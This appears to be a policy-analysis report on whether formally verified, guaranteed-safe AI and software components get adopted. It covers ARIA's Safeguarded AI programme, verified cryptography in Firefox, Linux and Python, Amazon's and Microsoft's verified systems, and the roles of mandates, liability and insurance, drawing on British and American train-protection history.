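ARIA committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple's thesis divided the work into three parts: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning to produce controllers that those tools could verify, and applications. The applications part was meant to answer the objection that nobody would use such systems. Success would mean an organisation maintaining a production deployment.

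This aim was well chosen because it specifies "maintaining". Many organisations will try something that a public agency pays for, but one that keeps a world model and its proofs up to date after the grant ends is paying for them itself.

The thesis says that an application suitable for an early demonstration would probably meet these criteria:

- **Scalability.** The problem comes in many sizes, from almost trivial to beyond what is practical today. A grid model can start with a few power stations and grow.
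- **Known in principle.** Scientists broadly understand the system and can measure it. The difficulty should lie in the number of moving parts.
- **Predictable in principle.** Tiny differences in starting conditions do not swamp the result.
- **Need for high trust.** AI faces serious barriers to adoption because it is unreliable, and a guarantee could address them directly.
- **No bias, or a plan for dealing with it.** The data and the model should not carry in hidden social biases.
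- **Large-scale relevance.** Mastering the problem would bring benefits on the scale of hundreds of millions of pounds a year.
- **An existing baseline.** Current methods, however approximate or costly, give the new system something to beat.

Only the criterion about trust describes a market closed to ordinary AI. Several of the others are meant to make a world model feasible, and they rule out many potential customers. The customer has to distrust AI and also understand its own operations well enough for someone to describe them mathematically. Because a working method must already exist, the guaranteed system has to compete with that method even where ordinary AI is absent.

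In August 2024 ARIA invited applications from product developers and from organisations that might become their customers. It restated the objection as the claim that guaranteed-safe AI would add no economic value beyond mainstream AI. In the first phase, about ten teams would share £5.4 million to study customers' needs, draft models and specifications by hand, and find a credible route to deployment. In the second, two to four teams would share a little over £8 million to build a proof of concept and a deployable product. The stretch goal was for an operator to use a guaranteed system in its daily work by 2028.

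The call asked for domains where unreliability was already keeping AI out, so applicants had an incentive to describe their domains that way. The claim in *ARIA SAGEflex* about grid operators may well be right, but it would be better evidence if it came from an operator who had considered the technique and turned it down. Applicants could also meet the call's measures of progress without any customer naming a price or promising to buy.

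### What supply-chain managers asked for

*Towards Self-healing Supply Chains* is a report by HASH, a venture-backed start-up. HASH's project with ARIA concerns the supply of biopharmaceuticals, which include vaccines and treatments made from living cells. During 2025, its staff interviewed potential customers, speaking to more than 80 supply-chain professionals at over 40 companies.

The pharmaceutical industry is a plausible source of demand for guaranteed-safe AI. Many of its products spoil outside a narrow temperature range, and some treatments are made from one patient's own cells, so a lost batch can't be replaced from stock. HASH argues that "mostly safe" behaviour is not enough here.

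The interviews give this view some support. Many practitioners said a major barrier to using an AI system was that they could not see the reasons behind its recommendations. Users often repeated the analysis by hand even when the system rarely made mistakes, so the AI added work instead of saving it. Pickering (2025), in *AI Adoption in Biopharmaceutical Supply Chains*, reported the same pattern from HASH's first 35 or so interviews, in which people were reluctant to rely on AI even when its error rate was negligible. If that is typical, people might not trust ordinary AI with decisions that affect patients even if it became very accurate.

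However, these people wanted traceability and explanation as well as assurance, and a proof mainly supplies assurance. It could show a planner that moving a batch of vaccine between countries keeps the risk of a shortage below an agreed limit, but not why the system chose that batch or that country. A cheaper product that displayed its reasoning and let people edit the result might satisfy many of the same customers.

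Many of HASH's interviewees did not want full automation in the near term and were strongly interested in systems whose decisions a person could check, change and approve. HASH answers that human checks are not enough if AI is to act at speed or at scale. This is a good argument about a future in which companies want AI to act that way, but most of the interviewees did not seem to want that yet.

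Shipping medicines at controlled temperatures shows where the value lies. HASH cites an estimate by the health-data company IQVIA that the pharmaceutical industry loses more than $35 billion a year to temperature excursions, in which a product gets too warm or too cold. The system HASH proposes would work like this:

1. It would combine sensor readings, the route and the weather to forecast that a shipment was heading out of its permitted range.
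2. It would consider the available responses, such as another route or a pause to stabilise the temperature.
3. It would simulate each response in a world model that includes how the product degrades and whether a replacement is available.
4. It would reject any response that broke the safety specification, for example by raising the risk of an excursion or by letting a spoiled product reach a patient.

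A guarantee would apply to the later steps, but a forecast alone might prevent many of the losses, because a human dispatcher who is warned in time can reroute the shipment. The $35 billion is the industry's total loss, so it is an upper limit on what any system could save. The extra value of a proof might be a small part of it.

HASH's plan for deployment raises the same difficulty. Companies would first bring their data together and document how they make decisions. They would then add monitoring, prediction, recommendations that a person approves, and finally automated action, in that order. Each stage is supposed to be useful on its own. This makes the plan easier to sell, but it also lets a customer get much of the benefit and stop before the stage where a guarantee matters most.

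Several of the obstacles HASH found have little to do with safety. The most consistent was access to usable data, which suppliers may be unable or unwilling to share. Some companies were also too busy replacing their main business software to consider a pilot. A proof would not remove these obstacles, and a world model needs even more data. Much of the knowledge behind important decisions also exists only in experienced people's heads. Whoever writes the safety specification will face Pickering's question of how companies can entrust decisions to AI when they cannot yet quantify what a good decision looks like.

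HASH does not report what any interviewee would pay for a guarantee. It gives pilot partners its platform for free, so the pilots don't show what customers would pay either. HASH also has a commercial interest in finding demand for guarantees, since it sells a platform that emphasises safety and auditability. Its interviews are fairly good evidence that these customers find something missing in ordinary AI, but much weaker evidence that they would buy a proof to fill that gap.

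### How closed these markets are

Both sectors already use AI in supporting roles. According to the UK government's interim AI adoption plan for clean energy, the electricity system uses AI to improve forecasts, get more out of equipment and support planning. For medicines, Pharma Manufacturing's *AI usage in pharma supply chain is moving from pilots to practical* (2025) covers a survey of 100 senior supply-chain leaders in Europe and North America for the industry conference LogiPharma, and describes a shift from reacting to problems towards preventing them.

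This makes the closed market smaller than phrases like "AI in the power grid" suggest, but it does not refute the view, because forecasting demand is very different from switching power stations on and off. What remains closed is mostly the market for AI that would act without anyone approving each step.

LogiPharma also reported barriers other than reliability. Air Cargo Week's *AI usage moves from pilot to pillar, claims LogiPharma in new report* lists internal resistance (70 per cent), regulatory uncertainty (58 per cent) and skills shortages (48 per cent). A proof might reassure a regulator and perhaps some reluctant staff. It would probably make the skills shortage worse, at least at first, because someone in the company has to understand what the proof assumes.

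### ARIA's change of course

ARIA's programme changed direction before it could put a guaranteed system in front of many customers.

ARIA first dropped the machine-learning work, for which it had planned to award £18 million to one organisation, with applications due by 1 October 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published that November, Dalrymple explained why he had stopped the selection. Over the previous 12 months, every leading model had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the programme needed would soon arrive by default, so a dedicated team to develop them was worth much less. He had also thought it more likely than not that he would select no applicant. ARIA put the £18 million into the tools instead.

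ARIA then cancelled the second phase of applications in physical systems such as grids and supply chains. ARIA had partly intended that phase to demonstrate a much less risky way to deploy powerful AI than giving everyone a general-purpose chat service. This made most sense if developers might keep dangerous dual-use AI, which is useful for attacks as well as legitimate work, off the open market. ARIA says on its programme page that rapid progress had falsified that hypothesis. It let the first-phase teams finish their projects and considered extensions for a few.

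Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, took over as director. Kathleen Fisher, who had led the HACMS programme at DARPA, had become ARIA's chief executive. The programme's original hope was to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable gatekeepers. In a new programme thesis published in May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely, and that the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient.

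Its first target is cybersecurity. The May 2026 call offered £20 million, mostly for teams that would use AI to build and verify security-critical software, and ARIA has since announced eight projects worth £22 million. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. In 2024 ARIA had left verified software out of its applications call, reasoning that the AI community already saw it as possible and valuable.

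### What the pivot says about demand

ARIA did not cite customers turning down guarantees as a reason for these decisions. When Dalrymple expected to select nobody for the machine-learning grant, he was judging the organisations that would build the technology, not potential buyers. The cancelled applications phase would have produced the deployable systems, so grid operators and drug companies had little to accept or refuse. The pivot therefore doesn't show that demand was lacking.

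However, the stated reasons weaken the commercial case. Faster progress in AI may make proofs cheaper, but it can also make ordinary AI seem adequate sooner, which would open the market to systems without guarantees. If dangerous capabilities are openly available, a gatekeeper cannot control access to them, which removes one of the benefits that might have justified its cost. If an international agreement is less likely, the leading AI powers are also less likely to commit together to guaranteed systems, and they were the largest source of demand in the original plan.

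The move to cybersecurity also postpones the more contested question of whether the operator of a national grid, for example, would pay for a bound on blackouts. ARIA had good reasons for the move, since critical systems need protection from AI-assisted attacks now and, as Dalrymple pointed out, results come faster in software than in physical infrastructure. But ARIA itself had said that people already accepted the value of verified software, so success there would reveal little about demand from physical industries. The phase that studied the needs of those industries had a budget equal to about 9 per cent of the programme's £59 million, and the phase that would have offered them a product did not go ahead.

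Even if it had gone ahead, it would have been a lenient test of whether customers will pay for guarantees. ARIA would have paid for much of the development, so an operator could have adopted the system without covering its full cost. Continued use after the grants ended would have been stronger evidence. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

Ammann's thesis retains the original claim that people don't adopt beneficial AI because they don't trust it. It lists grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trials among the areas that could benefit, and says there may be another call for applications in 2027. HASH planned to run pilots with multinational companies in 2026. If a pilot partner already had ordinary AI with human approval and still paid full price for a guarantee after the free period ended, it would be the kind of customer this view predicts.

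## The case that small verified parts spread without pressure

In both previous cases, a buyer compares the price of a guarantee with its benefits. A drop-in part may spread without such a buyer. Firefox users run encryption code that comes with a machine-checked proof, though hardly any of them chose it. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, replaced some of the old code with the verified code and shipped it with the browser.

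The argument for small parts has five premises:

1. The part has the same interface as the one it replaces, so nothing else needs rebuilding.
2. Its specification is short and rarely changes.
3. One proof covers every copy, so the cost per user is tiny.
4. End users decide nothing. A few engineers who understand the part choose it for everyone.
5. The part runs at least as fast as the old one.

In the adoption rule, an unchanged interface and a shared proof keep c small, and extra speed adds to b. A firm might then adopt the part even if it thought Δp, the reduction in risk, was close to zero. Leaving the choice to engineers also eases the problem Akerlof described, because they can judge encryption code far better than users can. Keeping the interface unchanged seems to matter a great deal. The seL4 kernel's proof is also free, but NIO still needed about 40 people to build everything around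 it.

### What the proofs cover

Cryptography is the best test of these premises because several verified libraries are in wide use. They all include code for Curve25519, an algorithm that lets two computers agree on a secret key over a connection that others can read. It does arithmetic on numbers about 255 bits long. A 64-bit processor has to split each number into four or five pieces and carry digits between them, and fast code handles the carries in intricate ways. A proof covers every input, including those that random testing would probably miss. If a carry went wrong for one input in 2⁶⁴, a computer testing a billion random inputs a second would take almost 600 years, on average, to find the error.

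HACL\* is a library of such algorithms in C. In *HACL*, Bhargavan, Beurdouche and colleagues describe verifying that the code for each algorithm uses memory safely, computes what the published standard prescribes, and follows rules that make it harder to learn secrets from how long it takes to run. They write the code in F\*, a language designed for proofs, and a compiler turns it into readable C.

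Fiat-Crypto generates only the big-number arithmetic inside cryptographic algorithms, with proofs in a tool called Coq. Google uses it in BoringSSL, its cryptographic library, and *The Last Mile* (2019) lists Chrome and Android among the products that contain Fiat-Crypto code.

Amazon's s2n-bignum also supplies arithmetic, but its proofs cover the machine instructions, so nobody has to trust a compiler. Amazon Science's *Formal verification makes RSA faster — and faster to deploy* gives the specification of a routine that multiplies two 256-bit numbers. If the memory holds a and b when the routine starts, it must hold a × b when the routine finishes, and the routine may otherwise change only a permitted set of registers. The proof assumes that Amazon's description of the processor is right, and the team checked that description extensively against real hardware. The proof does not cover timing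 leaks, which the programmers try to prevent with strict coding rules and tests.

These specifications are about as short and stable as any could be, since the meaning of multiplication will not change. But the list of algorithms changes, and new ones need their own proofs, including the replacements for those that quantum computers could break. Amazon's cloud business includes formal verification of these replacements in an account of its cryptographic work (AWS, 2026).

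Rival firms can also use the same proof. Amazon's main cryptographic library, AWS-LC, began as a copy of Google's BoringSSL (Kostic, Becker and colleagues, *Adoption of High-Assurance and Highly Performant Cryptographic Algorithms at AWS*, 2024). It now uses arithmetic from both Fiat-Crypto and s2n-bignum (Peng, *Formal Verification of AWS-LibCrypto*).

### How verified code reached Firefox, Linux and Python

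HACL\* became part of Project Everest, which Microsoft Research started in 2016 with the French research institute Inria and Carnegie Mellon University. The project aimed to replace the software behind secure web connections, from the arithmetic up to the protocols. *Project Everest* (Project Everest Team, 2025) reports that adopters took individual pieces instead.

Mozilla took about 17 algorithms from HACL\* for Firefox's cryptographic library. It could copy a few files into its own code without depending on the whole of HACL\*, and the team thinks this helped adoption a great deal.

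The Linux kernel got its verified Curve25519 code through WireGuard, a system for private network connections. In 2017 other researchers published a very fast version that used new Intel instructions. Mozilla and WireGuard were interested until testing revealed several bugs. The Everest researchers then built and verified a version based on the same idea, and it was faster than the original. This is good evidence that the proof itself can matter to adopters, because they had already lost interest in similar code without one.

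Python's maintainers turned to HACL\* after a security vulnerability catalogued in 2022. They started with hash functions, which compute a short fingerprint of a file or message, then added HMAC, which uses a hash and a secret key to detect tampering. Protzenko, one of HACL\*'s developers, announced in April 2025 that Python contained 15,000 lines of verified cryptography. But the maintainers of CPython, the standard version of Python, describe the verified HMAC as a fallback for when the one in OpenSSL, a widely used unverified library, is missing or disabled. Many Python programs therefore rarely run the verified HMAC.

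Verified components seldom matched existing interfaces at first, and they were easy to adopt largely because their developers had adapted them. A standard defines what an algorithm computes but not how other programs call it. Before Python could use HACL\*, its developers had to revise their code and proofs to handle running out of memory and to put six related hash functions behind one interface. At one point HACL\* had four different conventions for reporting errors. *Modularity, Code Specialization, and Zero-Cost Abstractions for Program Verification* (2021) describes many tedious tasks needed to match existing libraries, such as providing near-identical versions of an algorithm for different processors.

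Everest's larger system did less well than its small parts. Microsoft used the project's code for setting up secure connections as the default in early versions of msquic, its implementation of a new internet protocol. It switched to its own established library, Schannel, once that supported the latest standard. The same team built the small parts and the larger system with the same tools, but the comparison isn't clean, since the team never finished the proof for the connection code and Microsoft already owned the alternative. Still, the team concludes that large systems need too much integration work even when their designers intend them as drop-in replacements.

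### Microsoft's message checkers

EverParse, another Everest tool, is the closest match to the grid's verified message reader. An engineer describes the format of a message, and EverParse generates C code that checks incoming messages against that description, along with a proof that the code is correct and uses memory safely. Since 2021, code generated by EverParse has checked the outer headers of every message that enters or leaves the virtual network of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

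Some of these formats had no written standard. The team had to work out the structure of more than a hundred kinds of message from the behaviour of existing software, without copying its security flaws or rejecting messages that customers relied on. They wrote about 5,000 lines of format descriptions, from which EverParse generated 30,000 lines of C. So a verified part can spread without an existing specification if somebody is willing to reconstruct one.

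The product teams would accept at most a 2 per cent loss in throughput. EverParse met that limit, and some of its code was faster than the code it replaced because it avoided copying data. If it had missed the limit, the teams would probably have rejected it despite the proof.

### Speed against the old code

The Everest researchers knew from the start that they would have to match the speed of unverified code, and say that many conversations with potential adopters would otherwise have gone nowhere. The verified parts did well on this:

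| Verified part | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HACL\* and Fiat-Crypto, in C | Fastest unverified C | Can be as fast, with an ordinary compiler |
| Everest's Curve25519 for newer Intel processors | All other known versions at the time | Faster |
| Everest's AES-GCM, the cipher behind most secure web traffic | OpenSSL | As fast or faster |
| s2n-bignum's RSA signing on Amazon's Graviton2 processor | Amazon's earlier code | 33 to 94 per cent more signatures per second |
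| s2n-bignum's Curve25519 on Graviton2 | Amazon's earlier code | 98 per cent more operations per second |

The C result comes from *The Last Mile* and the last row from AWS (2024). The C code depends on an unverified compiler, so it gains some of its speed by weakening the guarantee.

Matching the speed of old code can take a lot of work. Everest's first assembly version of AES-GCM was 6.5 times slower than OpenSSL's. The researchers caught up by verifying OpenSSL's own code, which was so intricate that one of them spent two days convinced it contained a mistake before proving that it didn't.

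Speed alone can justify a switch. For one common key length, Amazon's new RSA code makes 541 signatures a second, up from 299 with the old code. A firm that needed 1,000 machines for this task would now need about 550, whatever it believed about the risk of bugs.

It is less clear how much of this speed is due to verification. AWS's *An unexpected discovery* reports that verified code is often faster than the code it replaces, because fixing bugs found during the proof can speed it up and because engineers feel able to try bolder optimisations. Amazon's *Formally verified AES-XTS* describes encryption code so complex that manual review could not guarantee its correctness. But the RSA improvement came from better algorithms and careful tuning, which an unverified rewrite could also have used. An automated tool also found an arrangement of the instructions that would have made signing with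 3,072-bit keys about 9 per cent faster still, but Amazon left it out of AWS-LC because it was hard to verify.

### Amazon's authorisation engine

Amazon's authorisation engine decides whether to allow each request to its cloud services. More than 200 services together call it over a billion times a second. Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues explain in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* that after about a decade, engineers found it increasingly hard to improve the engine without risking disrupting customers. They chose verification so they could change the engine quickly and safely. Much of the benefit therefore belongs in b.

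They replaced the engine in these steps:

1. They wrote a specification based on the old engine's code and documentation. Early tests against the old engine exposed 13 differences, which they corrected.
2. They wrote a new engine in Dafny, a language designed for verification, and proved that it matched the specification. They also proved 52 properties of the specification, for example that an explicit refusal overrides any permission.
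3. They built a compiler to translate the engine into readable Java, so that the old engine's operators could review it without learning Dafny.
4. They ran the new engine alongside the old one on live requests, while customers still received the old engine's answers. This exposed seven more mismatches, all due to errors or gaps in the specification. In one case the team had left out milliseconds to simplify the proofs, and a few decisions turned out to depend on them.
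5. The eighth version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests. Amazon launched it in early 2024 and kept the old engine running in the background for another month, again without finding a difference.

The proof shows that the new engine matches its specification. The conclusion that it also behaves like the old engine rests on 10¹⁵ tests, which leave some doubt. If later requests resemble the tested ones, the rate of mismatches is very likely below three in 10¹⁵, but at a billion requests a second that could still mean a mismatch about every four days. The extra month of comparison was a sensible precaution.

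On average, the new engine took 65 per cent less time per decision, making it about three times as fast. The project took four years and produced about 3,300 lines of Java. The effort was split evenly between writing and proving the engine, building the compiler, and testing. Chakarov and colleagues don't give the total labour, but the paper has 38 authors, all of whom worked on it at Amazon.

This is a harder case than cryptography because the specification was neither short nor available in advance. Amazon also had to pay for all the work itself, which it could justify because a single engine handles so many requests. A smaller company with its own authorisation rules would have similar work to do but far fewer requests to spread the cost over.

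### Rust in Android

The programming language Rust gives a weaker guarantee for much less effort. Its compiler rejects most code that could misuse memory, and programmers don't have to write a specification or a proof. The compiler does not check that the program does the right thing. Programmers can mark sections as "unsafe" to do things the compiler cannot check, and about 4 per cent of Android's Rust code is in such sections.

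Google adopted Rust mainly for new Android code, which avoided the work of rewriting old components. The Hacker News (2025) reports that memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 they made up less than 20 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time.

Rust's effect on developers' daily work may better explain why it spread. Vander Stoep, who works on Android security at Google, compared Rust and C++ changes of similar size, made by overlapping groups of programmers. The Rust changes needed about 20 per cent fewer revisions and spent about 25 per cent less time in review. Google had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Programmers would value these benefits even if they never thought about attackers.

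The comparison is observational, and teams may choose Rust for newer, tidier projects that would have gone well in any language. Google also has an interest in showing that its policy worked. Still, the differences are large, and the gap in withdrawals appears for every size of change in each of the three years Google examined.

Vander Stoep also claims that Rust code has a thousand times fewer memory-safety vulnerabilities per line. This is based on one vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, which Google caught before release, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million lines in C and C++. One case is too few to estimate a rate precisely, but even five would be one per million lines, a thousandth of the historical rate. The bigger uncertainty is that much of the Rust code is new, so attackers and researchers have had less time to find its flaws.

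### Who paid, and which parts they chose

None of these parts came from an ordinary market in which customers pay for guarantees. When Everest began, 25 researchers and engineers had volunteered for a five-year plan, most of them from Microsoft and a few from French research institutions. Amazon and Google could spread their costs over very large businesses. Everest, Amazon and Google also all chose targets where verification was likely to succeed and easy to justify. The Everest researchers call cryptography a great domain for proofs because so much security depends on it and its specifications are clear.

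This objection applies more to producing verified parts than to adopting them. Python is free software, and its maintainers adopted verified code without paying for the verification. One developer integrated a verified implementation of Curve25519 into WireGuard. Research money had already paid for the proofs, so adopters did not need to be rich.

Amazon's projects are the best evidence that a company will pay to produce a verified part when no law requires it. But Amazon is unusual because it owns the machines that run faster as a result. Its own business would also suffer badly from a faulty authorisation engine, so its share of the loss, s, is high. A firm that sells a component to others keeps less of the benefit.

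The successes also don't show how often verified parts fail to spread. Cryspen (2023), a company that develops verified cryptography, estimated that almost every modern cryptographic algorithm probably had a verified implementation somewhere. Many of these were research code, with interfaces and specifications that ordinary developers would find hard to use. A proof alone was evidently not enough to get them adopted.

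The claim that these parts spread "without pressure" also needs some qualification. Python's maintainers acted after a vulnerability, and Microsoft used records of past vulnerabilities to decide where to use EverParse first. Everest began after several highly publicised attacks and bugs in secure web connections. No regulator forced these decisions, but visible failures of the old code made them easier to justify.

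### Failures and upkeep

In 1977 the computer scientist Richard DeMillo and two colleagues predicted that program verification would fail. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by discussing and reusing it, and that nobody would do this with long, dull proofs about programs. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, cites the CompCert compiler as a counterexample, because its proof increased people's confidence in it. However, the adopters of HACL\*, EverParse and Amazon's engine all wanted C or Java code that their own engineers could read. DeMillo's group seems to have been wrong that verification would fail but partly right about trust, since adopters still relied on human review as well as the proof.

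The Everest researchers report that much of their deployed code has run for several years without incident, though they are judging their own work. They also found 26 bugs in their verification tool, F\*, that could have let it accept a false proof, and three were still open in 2025. Six bugs in the compiler that produces the C code got past every automatic check, and the team traced them after tests gave wrong results. Amazon's team also found errors in its specification and its new compiler. As with CompCert, the errors tended to be in parts the proof did not cover.

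Upkeep is a bigger burden. Automated tools search for many of these proofs, and a trivial change, such as renaming a variable, can make the search fail even though the code is still correct. Research that the Everest team cites found this instability in 2 to 5 per cent of the proofs in various finished projects. HACL\* was tied to an old version of F\* for a time, and updating it took nearly a year.

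At Amazon, most changes to the code or tools broke at least one proof, which delayed deployment by up to 14 days. The engineers reduced the fragile proof steps from 41 to 4 by spelling out more of the reasoning, which lengthened the proofs in one module from 300 lines to 1,100. Chakarov and colleagues still say they can change the engine faster than before, which is plausible because the old engine needed such cautious review.

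Users of a shared part avoid most of this work as long as its developers maintain it. If the developers stop, others can maintain the code because the C is readable, and the Everest researchers found that this reassured adopters. But once someone edits the C by hand, the proof no longer applies to it. Microsoft's setup for EverParse avoids this problem because the build system regenerates the C whenever a format description changes.

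### Conditions for a part to spread

A world model of a power grid could meet some of the conditions that helped these parts to spread:

| Condition | Can a grid's world model meet it? |
|---|---|
| Someone has fitted the part to the adopter's interface | Yes, if a checked layer passes on commands in the existing format |
| The specification is short and stable | Partly; a limit on blackouts can be short, but the model behind it is long and changes with the grid |
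| Many users share one proof | Mostly no; each grid is different, though operators could share models of common equipment |
| The adopter can try the part on live work first | Partly; a checker can run in the background, but blackouts are too rare to confirm a bound on them |
| Speed or easier changes help to pay for it | Uncertain; checking takes time, but a proven bound might let the operator hold less plant in reserve |
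| A few experts can make the choice | Partly; the operator's engineers can assess it, but its board and regulator also have a say |

The failure to share a proof is probably the most serious, because each operator then has to pay for its own model, as Amazon paid for its own engine. The small program that checks a proof certificate has much better prospects, because it could be the same for every grid, its specification would stay fixed, and operators would not have to rebuild it when the grid changed. Tools of this kind could spread widely even if each world model still needed its own customer.

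## The case that adoption needs law, liability or insurance

Verified cryptography spread because a few engineers could swap it in with almost no burden on anyone else. A power-grid controller with a proven limit on blackouts would be expensive for its operator, while other people would get most of the benefit. Some supporters of guaranteed-safe AI therefore expect developers and customers to keep declining it until a law, a court or an insurer changes what they stand to lose.

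Competition strengthens this argument. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that an AI company that holds back loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. According to Gilman, in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both said they would stop if everyone else agreed to. Companies might likewise accept an expensive guarantee if their rivals had to pay for one too.

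### Who has to prove what

People who hold this view want to require developers to show that a system is safe before putting it on the market. *Affirmative safety* (2024) notes that high-risk industries with mature risk management already work this way. Dalrymple and colleagues want the same for AI above some threshold of risk or capability, and compare it with aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices.

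The strictest version comes from the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, would enforce the burden of proof through computer chips:

1. Society agrees on safety standards, and people write them as formal specifications with help from AI.
2. AI systems write a program together with a proof that it meets the specification.
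3. The chip checks the proof before it runs the program. Checking is easy: one widely used proof checker is about 300 lines of code.
4. If the proof is missing or wrong, the program does not run.

The law would require makers of powerful hardware to ensure that it "would not run code which doesn't carry a proof of compliance". This would replace most ordinary AI. Tegmark and Omohundro think neural networks are too messy to verify, so they expect AI to turn what the networks have learned into conventional code. They accept that this might be very expensive, and ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion.

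They also argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful enough AI may find. This is logically correct for a computer with a finite number of states. But a regulator would know only that nobody had found a proof yet, which is also true of many safe systems, so the rule would keep those off the market too.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, asks for less at first. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that providers should have to show that their systems meet specified criteria, and added "If that's not possible, so be it" (Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*). That December he proposed that regulators "require proofs that systems will not exhibit certain obviously unacceptable behaviors", such as copying themselves, breaking into other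 computers or defaming real people (Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*). He expects provably safe AI to exist eventually and wants governments to mandate it once it does. In a September 2026 interview, NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he compares the requirement to a barrier across a track rather than a marshal waving a flag to slow the cars down.

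The precedents support placing the burden of proof on developers more strongly than they support requiring mathematical proof. A drug company shows that a medicine is safe through clinical trials on a limited number of people. A regulator could likewise put the whole burden on AI developers and still accept evaluations and red-teaming as evidence. Such a law would encourage the adoption of guaranteed-safe components only if it set a standard of evidence that ordinary testing could not meet.

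### How each kind of pressure changes the decision

A mandate has the same effect on the grid operator as a board that bars unverified AI. It rules out the ordinary controller, so the operator buys the guaranteed one, which is still worth £90,000 a year more to it than the old control system. A mandate that binds every firm also lowers c, the cost of the guarantee, for developers in a race, because their rivals face the same delay.

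But if the guarantee cost £300,000 a year instead of £200,000, the operator would lose £10,000 by using it and would go without AI. That would be good for society only if the ordinary controller was risky enough. If its yearly risk of a blackout was 1 per cent, society would avoid an expected loss of £200,000 a year, but if the risk was 0.2 per cent, society would give up an expected gain of the same size.

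Liability raises s, the share of the loss that the operator bears, and in this example the share has to exceed 44 per cent before the guarantee is worth buying. Under a negligence rule, an operator pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. In a well-known test from 1947, the American judge Learned Hand held that a party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. This is the same as the adoption rule for an operator that bears the whole loss and gets no other benefit from the guarantee. A £200,000 guarantee that prevents £450,000 of expected harm easily meets the test, so a court could call the operator negligent for declining it. In practice the court would need good evidence of how much risk the guarantee would have removed, and the operator would point out that everyone else in the industry relied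 on tests.

Strict liability avoids that argument because the defendant pays no matter how careful it was. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive partly adopts this approach. It counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault, starting with products sold from December 2026. It covers injuries and damage to consumers' property, but not a factory's lost production, which could be a large part of the cost of a blackout.

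When an operator buys insurance, the premium reflects the insurer's estimate of the risk instead of the operator's. Suppose an insurer covers the operator's £10 million share of a blackout and charges the expected loss plus 30 per cent. At a 1 per cent risk the premium is £130,000, and a guarantee that cuts the risk to 0.1 per cent lowers it to £13,000. The saving of £117,000 doesn't cover the guarantee's £200,000 price. If the operator were liable for the full £50 million, the saving would be £585,000 and the guarantee would pay for itself. Insurance therefore does little to encourage adoption unless the law already makes the operator responsible for the damage. It also depends on the insurer estimating the risk better than the operator does, which is doubtful for rare failures of a new technology.

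### Britain's partial train protection

Automatic train protection (ATP) is a close historical parallel to the checked layer around a grid controller, which blocks any action that would make recovery impossible. ATP continuously calculates the highest speed from which a train can still stop before the next red signal, and applies the brakes if the driver exceeds it.

After a crash at Clapham Junction in London killed 35 people in 1988, the official inquiry recommended fitting automatic train protection (ATP) across the network once pilot schemes had finished. The plan was dropped in 1995 because of its cost, according to Brightmine's *The future for UK train protection systems*. The transport secretary told Parliament that the accidents ATP would prevent caused about 3 per cent of railway deaths and injuries, excluding trespassers and suicides (Hansard (1995)). ABCtales' *The Toss of a Coin*,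 a memoir-style account and so a weak source, puts the cost at about £14 million per life saved.

Railtrack, the company that then owned the track, chose the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which checks trains only at fixed points near signals. Railtrack estimated that it would prevent about 65 per cent of the accidents caused by trains passing red signals, at about 20 per cent of the cost of ATP. If ATP would have prevented all of them, and if £14 million is roughly right, the choice looked like this:

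| Decision | Cost, relative to ATP | Accidents prevented | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit TPWS to an unprotected railway | 20% | 65% | about £4 million |
| Fit ATP to an unprotected railway | 100% | 100% | £14 million |
| Fit ATP to a railway that already has TPWS | 100% | The remaining 35% | £40 million |

Once the cheap system is in place, the full system costs nearly three times as much per life saved, although its price and performance haven't changed. Likewise, each improvement in ordinary AI testing and monitoring would leave fewer accidents for a guarantee to prevent, making a full architecture harder to justify on cost.

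Even TPWS, the cheap system, needed legal backing. The government laid the regulations on train protection before Parliament in August 1999, with a cost-benefit assessment of TPWS (Hansard (2000)). Accidents also changed minds. The pilot ATP scheme came into full operation only after a crash at Southall in 1997 gave the industry a reason to finish it. In October 1999, another collision, at Ladbroke Grove, killed 31 people.

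In March 2001, a joint inquiry into the two crashes asked for a law requiring full protection by 2008 on every route where trains exceed 160 km/h, according to Railway Gazette's *Law may impose ETCS in Britain*. A later review for the safety regulator, HSE's *Train Protection*, concluded that this timetable was inappropriate, but also found serious errors in the industry's own economic analysis. Engineers were still fitting the full system to the East Coast Main Line in the mid-2020s.

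Britain's choice seems to have been reasonable. The rail regulator, ORR, says that TPWS was installed quickly and dramatically reduced the risk from trains passing red signals. The main doubt is whether a rare catastrophe should be reduced to a single expected value, a practice that Riddington, Beck and Cowie question in *Evaluating train protection systems*, a paper that grew out of work for the joint inquiry. If a society dreads one crash that kills 30 people more than it dreads 30 accidents that kill one person each, it would pay more for ATP than the table suggests.

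### The American mandate

American railways had a chance to adopt a similar technology voluntarily. During the 1980s they developed train control systems meant to bring business benefits as well as safety. In 1993 the industry association and the Burlington Northern railway withdrew their support, with "little or no public explanation", according to a benefit-cost report by the Federal Railroad Administration.

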